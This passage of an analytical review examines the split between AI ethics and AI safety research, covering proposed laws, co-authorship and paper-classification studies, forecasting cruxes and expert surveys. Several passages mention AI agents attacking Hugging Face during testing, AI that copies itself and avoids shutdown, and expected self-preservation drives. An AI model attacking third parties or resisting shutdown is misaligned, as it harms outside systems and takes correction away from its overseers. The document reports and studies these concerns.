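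In a third effort, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill that people in Congress considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

### What the two sides want from the law

These bills combine several legal instruments, and the two diagnoses support some of them equally.

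| Instrument | Diagnosis behind it | Do both sides back it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Both: companies shift costs, and capable systems can do great harm | Largely |
| Labour and data rights | Political economy | Ethics scholars do; safety groups seldom campaign for them |
| Competition law | Political economy | No; some safety researchers fear that more rivals would mean less caution |
| Capability thresholds | Optimization | Safety groups mostly do; ethics scholars object if nothing covers smaller systems |
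| Outside testing | Both | Yes, but they want to test for different things |
| Whistleblower protection | Both | Yes, though most bills protect only some disclosures |
| Pause | Mainly optimization | Some on each side, for different reasons |

Liability appeals to both ethics and safety researchers because it makes companies pay for the accidents they cause. It works less well for the disasters that worry safety researchers most. Suppose a company worth $300 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $3 billion. After an extinction, nobody could sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious candidate.

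The demands come closest to being opposite on competition law. AI Now wants stronger enforcement because it blames much of the harm on a few companies' power. But in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams with more rivals take fewer precautions, so anyone who trusts that model will hesitate to break up OpenAI. Competition law can also forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down together, and Amodei has asked governments to help with such agreements. A regulator could pursue both aims by permitting a public agreement on safety limits while still stopping the same companies from fixing prices or buying up their suppliers, but it would need to supervise them closely.

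Whistleblower protection looks like the easiest point of agreement between ethics and safety researchers, but that depends on which disclosures a law covers. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or labour commissioner about a breach of its safety rules or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would not have covered Gebru's complaints about biased and undocumented training data, or protected Korbak for speaking to METR, which is an outside evaluator and not a public official. To be useful to both groups, a law would have to protect warnings about discrimination and working conditions, and let employees speak to approved evaluators.

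People who disagree about nearly everything else can support the same pause. Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow the training of larger models and limit the rise in nearby residents' electricity bills. Ethics and safety researchers would want to end the moratorium at different times, as they would have with the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

### Rules for only the largest models

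The sharpest legal dispute is over how large a model must be before a law covers it. People who fear losing control of AI think it prudent to start with the largest models, because dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first and their developers can afford the precautions. They see no use in putting the same duties on a small firm's spelling checker. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a guide by the bill's supporters, emphasized that nearly all startups would have little or nothing new to do.

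To ethics researchers, the same threshold can look like an exemption for everyday harm. The software that assessed a deaf applicant's interview at Intuit didn't have to cost $100 million to train. Neither underpaying the workers in Nairobi nor a teenager's suicide would have counted as a "critical harm" under SB 1047. A law that defines the danger as mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage excludes most of what ethics scholars study, however often it happens. Gebru would add that companies help write such definitions, and Anthropic's draft is a good example.

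A threshold can also stop covering models that are just as dangerous as before. SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. If better methods and cheaper chips halve the cost of a given ability every year, a model that cost $400 million to train in 2024 would cost $50 million in 2027 and would no longer be covered. The state could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

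Safety researchers have a good reply to part of this. Regulatory capture usually means rules that established companies can afford and small rivals can't. SB 1047 exempted the small rivals, and most of the largest companies fought it. The bill's duties were also explicitly additional to those under other laws, so a company accused of discrimination could not have used it as a defence. Laws based on use can also miss harm done during testing. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, no customer had yet used them to hire, lend or diagnose, so a law like Colorado's would not have applied. The obvious way to cover that case is a rule for developers of very capable models.

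The reply works only if the narrow law leaves broader ones in place. A threshold on its own decides who gets extra duties, but if the law also preempts state rules on the same subject, it can free everyone below the threshold from those rules without replacing them. Critics should therefore look at the preemption clause before the number of operations that sets the threshold. The EU's approach is better in this respect because its extra duties for the largest models add to basic duties for other general-purpose models and separate rules for high-risk uses.

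Even a law that doesn't override other laws takes up legislators' time, and an ethics scholar may reasonably suspect that a governor who has signed one AI bill feels less pressure to sign another. California offers some support for this, since AB 2930, a bill on biased decision tools, died in the summer when SB 1047 got most of the attention. But Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that year, and employers and software companies had their own reasons to oppose AB 2930. Safety groups that want allies against the next attempt at preemption could easily test the suspicion by campaigning for a bill like AB 2930 when it returns.

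## Whether the cases are typical: publication records and expert surveys

The researchers in these seven cases made the news because they resigned, lost their jobs or signed open letters. Most people in both fields do none of these things. They publish papers, usually with colleagues, so a large collection of papers is a better guide to how researchers in the two fields normally treat each other.

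### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They looked for 114 terms typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that used a term but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. The number of these papers per year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

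Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so scores run from 0 (only ethics terms) to 1 (only safety terms). About 45 percent of the papers were purely safety, 46 percent purely ethics, and fewer than 10 percent mixed. They scored authors in the same way, then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

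Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two authors from the same field, which was 83.1 percent overall. Random pairing would have produced about 50 percent. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall share because a link between the fields counts in each field's own figure but only once in the total. For every such link, there were about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 of every 5.9 links were within one field.

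The three percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one field or the other, so the calculation apparently assigns authors with mixed records to the nearer field. These made up 51 percent of the authors in the network. A researcher who wrote about bias one year and deception the next would be counted in only one field.

The method also makes co-authors look alike, because a joint paper counts towards both authors' scores. Suppose each author had written three papers, and a coin toss had decided the topic of each paper. Two people who had written one of those papers together would land in the same camp 62.5 percent of the time, even if neither cared what the other worked on. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1 percent was well above what they found in networks where they had shuffled the authors' labels. But shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison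 can't separate it from a real preference for one's own field. The preference is probably real but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

Their measure of distance supports a milder conclusion. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who only share a co-author are two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled networks. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics scholars are scattered among themselves as well as separated from safety researchers.

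Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. Their summary attributes more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was 86.4 percent when the labels were random, so hardly any of this concentration is peculiar to ethics and safety. In many networks, a few well-connected people provide most of the links, much as most flights between small cities go through a few big airports.

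Sorting papers by keyword is the study's other weakness. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. But the safety keywords also appeared in 41 percent of the papers that should not have matched, and the ethics keywords in 56 percent. The language model seems to have fixed most of this, since two people checked 120 of its decisions and one agreed with 109 of them, the other with 113. But the model only filtered out papers. The keywords still determined each remaining paper's field, and the safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation". A paper on testing hiring software for racial bias could therefore count as mixed even if it did not address loss of control.

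### How often the fields discuss each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) mostly avoided this problem by sorting papers by source. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety has no such conferences, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers. They included preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had left out. Preprints matter here because researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

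GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tension between the two fields. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions them and 4 if they are its main topic. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, so each paper has one of four combinations of high and low scores.

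| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Across both fields, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged. They outnumbered confrontational papers by more than 100 to 1. Only 32 papers were confrontational, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits the cases, where ethics scholars usually made the attack. Still, only about one ethics paper in 68 was confrontational. Bridging papers outnumbered confrontational ones by 59 to 32 overall, but among ethics papers, 21 were bridging and 26 were confrontational.

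"Disengagement" is a loaded word for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but a low score can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone writing about biased loan decisions has no particular reason to bring up runaway agents. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing.

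Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rare groups, and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. If they agree on 70 percent of papers and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.4. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first compared their scores with the model's, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever it disagreed with them, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores are no longer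 an independent check on the model.

The counts for the small groups are therefore uncertain. If 1 percent of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model first classified as disengaged belonged in a rare group, that group would gain 34 papers, more than the total number of confrontational papers. A random check of 100 papers would find none of these errors more than a third of the time. The main result is much more certain, because even a 3 percent error rate would leave more than 90 percent of the papers disengaged.

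A count of research papers will also miss most quarrels. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at FAccT, and by these criteria it would probably count as disengaged, since it is about language models, not safety researchers. Its authors criticized the safety field later, in a statement on DAIR's website and in interviews. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge not covering social media or the forums where safety researchers argue. Researchers from the two fields may well be ruder to each other there, but those who fight in public account for a small part of either field's research.

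### Topics they share and topics they don't

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classified the risks and remedies in each paper. Ethics papers were almost the only ones to discuss racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and the lack of a way to appeal automated decisions. Safety papers were almost the only ones to discuss catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, collusion between agents, and reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Few researchers outside ethics worked with the people a system affects, and few outside safety traced the circuits inside a model.

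The two fields still overlap a good deal. Researchers in both worry that nobody can explain what models do, that standard tests measure the wrong thing, that developers reveal too little about their data, and that governments coordinate badly. But they often address different questions about the same subject. Ethics papers on data examine where it came from and whether it includes abusive or copyrighted material, while safety papers examine what a model memorizes and how well it copes with new data. On governance, ethics papers mostly discuss who is liable, while safety papers mostly discuss how to make systems robust. This closely resembles the legislation, where people in both fields supported outside testing but wanted to test for different things.

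Papers that engage with the other field tend to discuss values. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. In a bridging paper, a researcher might use a training method from safety research to study whose values a model should follow. In a confrontational one, a researcher might deny that engineers can combine values people disagree about into one target. About 20 percent of disengaged papers were about making models robust to attack or error, while none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers were.

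Papers from the three rare groups also disagreed less than one might expect. Another OpenAI model recorded 1,254 instances in which one of these papers discussed a risk or remedy. The paper endorsed it in 71 percent of them, accepted it with conditions in 26 percent, and contested it in 1.4 percent. Nobody checked these classifications independently, so they deserve less trust than the main result. The papers that discussed competition between developers largely agreed that it weakens precautions, and differed mainly over whether anybody could enforce an agreement to cooperate.

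### Forecasters who looked for their own cruxes

Publication records show that researchers work apart, but not why they reach different conclusions. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, to find out why they disagreed. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The institute released the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

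Of the 11 sceptics, nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

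The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4's release. Both sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

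The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For the best cruxes, each person estimated how likely a "yes" was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, or roughly 5 percent.

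That low figure is less discouraging than it looks, because events can change many minds without narrowing the average gap. A person's present estimate should already be the average of their possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose both sides give a dangerous finding a 20 percent chance. A worried person now at 20 percent would go to 40 if it happened and 15 if it didn't, and a sceptic now at 1 percent would go to 4 or 0.25. The gap would become 36 points or 14.75, for a weighted average of 19, the same as today. The average can shrink only if the two disagree about how likely the finding is.

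The sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. Their most informative questions were about lethal technologies and AI that harmfully seeks power, while the concerned group's were about progress in alignment. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, though nobody has shown that the agents sought power for its own sake. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

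Expectations about speed explained more of the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics, to a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and widespread misery.

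The dates reflected more general beliefs. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of reasoning. Concerned participants pointed to the arrival of humans, which drove many less intelligent species to extinction. Evidence about AI alone may not settle this disagreement.

The sceptics were not a sample of AI ethics scholars, and the organizers chose all the participants because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy funded the project and recommended some of the concerned participants. Still, many ethics scholars might accept one sceptic's view that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because either risk was far too high. Settling the probability would therefore not have changed that person's conclusion about policy.

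### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. Their answers clustered into two views. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

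The clusters come from correlations, some of them weak, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Safety researchers in this sample were close to the academics on whether self-preservation would emerge, averaging 3.71 on a five-point scale against 3.35. They differed much more on whether people could simply switch off a badly behaved AI, with safety researchers averaging 1.29 and the academics 2.93.

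The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may help a little, but worried people have more reason to read about the subject, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours studying the arguments and hardly changed their views.

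Only about 10 percent of the people Field wrote to replied, and 9 percent of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge. The survey had no separate group of ethics scholars. Many of them would fit neither cluster, because they would agree that AI is a controllable tool but see danger in how much control a few companies have over it. The survey's contrast between "controllable" and "uncontrollable" leaves out that view.

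### Money, methods and careers

Some of the separation comes less from belief than from how people enter each field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models. They argue that the safety community is held together by forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, each of which supports the others. Someone who enters this way can learn the field's concepts, meet its funders and find work without attending an ethics conference.

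Money helped the AI safety community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but the community carried on, which suggests that it didn't depend on one donor. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their study, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that nobody has studied the culture of AI ethics as closely. It is therefore hard to know whether ethics scholars' conferences and training keep outsiders away as effectively.

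Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. They grouped the researchers as technical, sociotechnical, governance or philosophical, and asked them to rate the seriousness of four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. The ratings did not differ noticeably between the groups. But technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and were less inclined than sociotechnical researchers to think that studies of human subjects would help.

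Part of the reason is a lack of time and funding, which respondents named as the biggest and second-biggest obstacles to such studies. One lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A student said their supervisor cared only about benchmarks, so the solution was to "shoehorn in" important questions while making the work look like ordinary AI research. Researchers who can only afford to study models will find faults in models, while those who interview workers or patients are more likely to find faults in how a company treats them. Research methods may therefore influence where each group thinks harm comes from.

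Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together. People who attend it are probably friendlier to the other side than most. The sample of 93 is also too small to rule out moderate differences in how the two sides see the risks. Their agreement shows that researchers can rank dangers similarly and still work separately. Even in this group, one interviewee complained that "the safety groups have money and presence".

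### Evidence on the four cruxes

The best-supported crux is time horizon, or at least the factual part of it. Rosenberg and colleagues' groups were four centuries apart on when AI would take over from humans, but much closer on what might eventually happen. Nobody asked them how to weigh a harm that has already happened against a disaster that may never come, the question that divides Gebru and Amodei. The experiments on distraction measured what people worry about but not what they would give up, so they don't settle that question either.

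The evidence on what each group thinks causes harm is indirect. Ethics papers concentrate on discrimination, work and accountability, and safety papers on the behaviour of models and agents. This fits the idea that the groups blame different things, but researchers' topics don't always reflect their views on the causes of harm. An engineer may study reward hacking because a supervisor does, and still think that the profit motive causes most of the damage.

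The only evidence on neutrality is a hint in the papers that argue about whose values a model should follow. Field's tool and agent views do not settle the question, because someone can call AI a tool and still think that its design favours its owners. None of these studies tests the last crux, which is whether to work inside the companies or against them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the effect of funding on confrontation as an open question, and the co-authorship study did not sort researchers by employer.

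A better test would repeat Rosenberg and colleagues' project with ethics scholars instead of superforecasters, and ask about priorities as well as probabilities. Participants could say how they would divide a fixed budget between the two fields' problems, then divide it again assuming that OpenAI had become a public laboratory, that alignment was solved, or that evaluators had stopped a profitable launch. If a safety researcher moved most of the money once alignment was solved, and an ethics scholar moved almost none, the origin of harm would be a crux only for the safety researcher.
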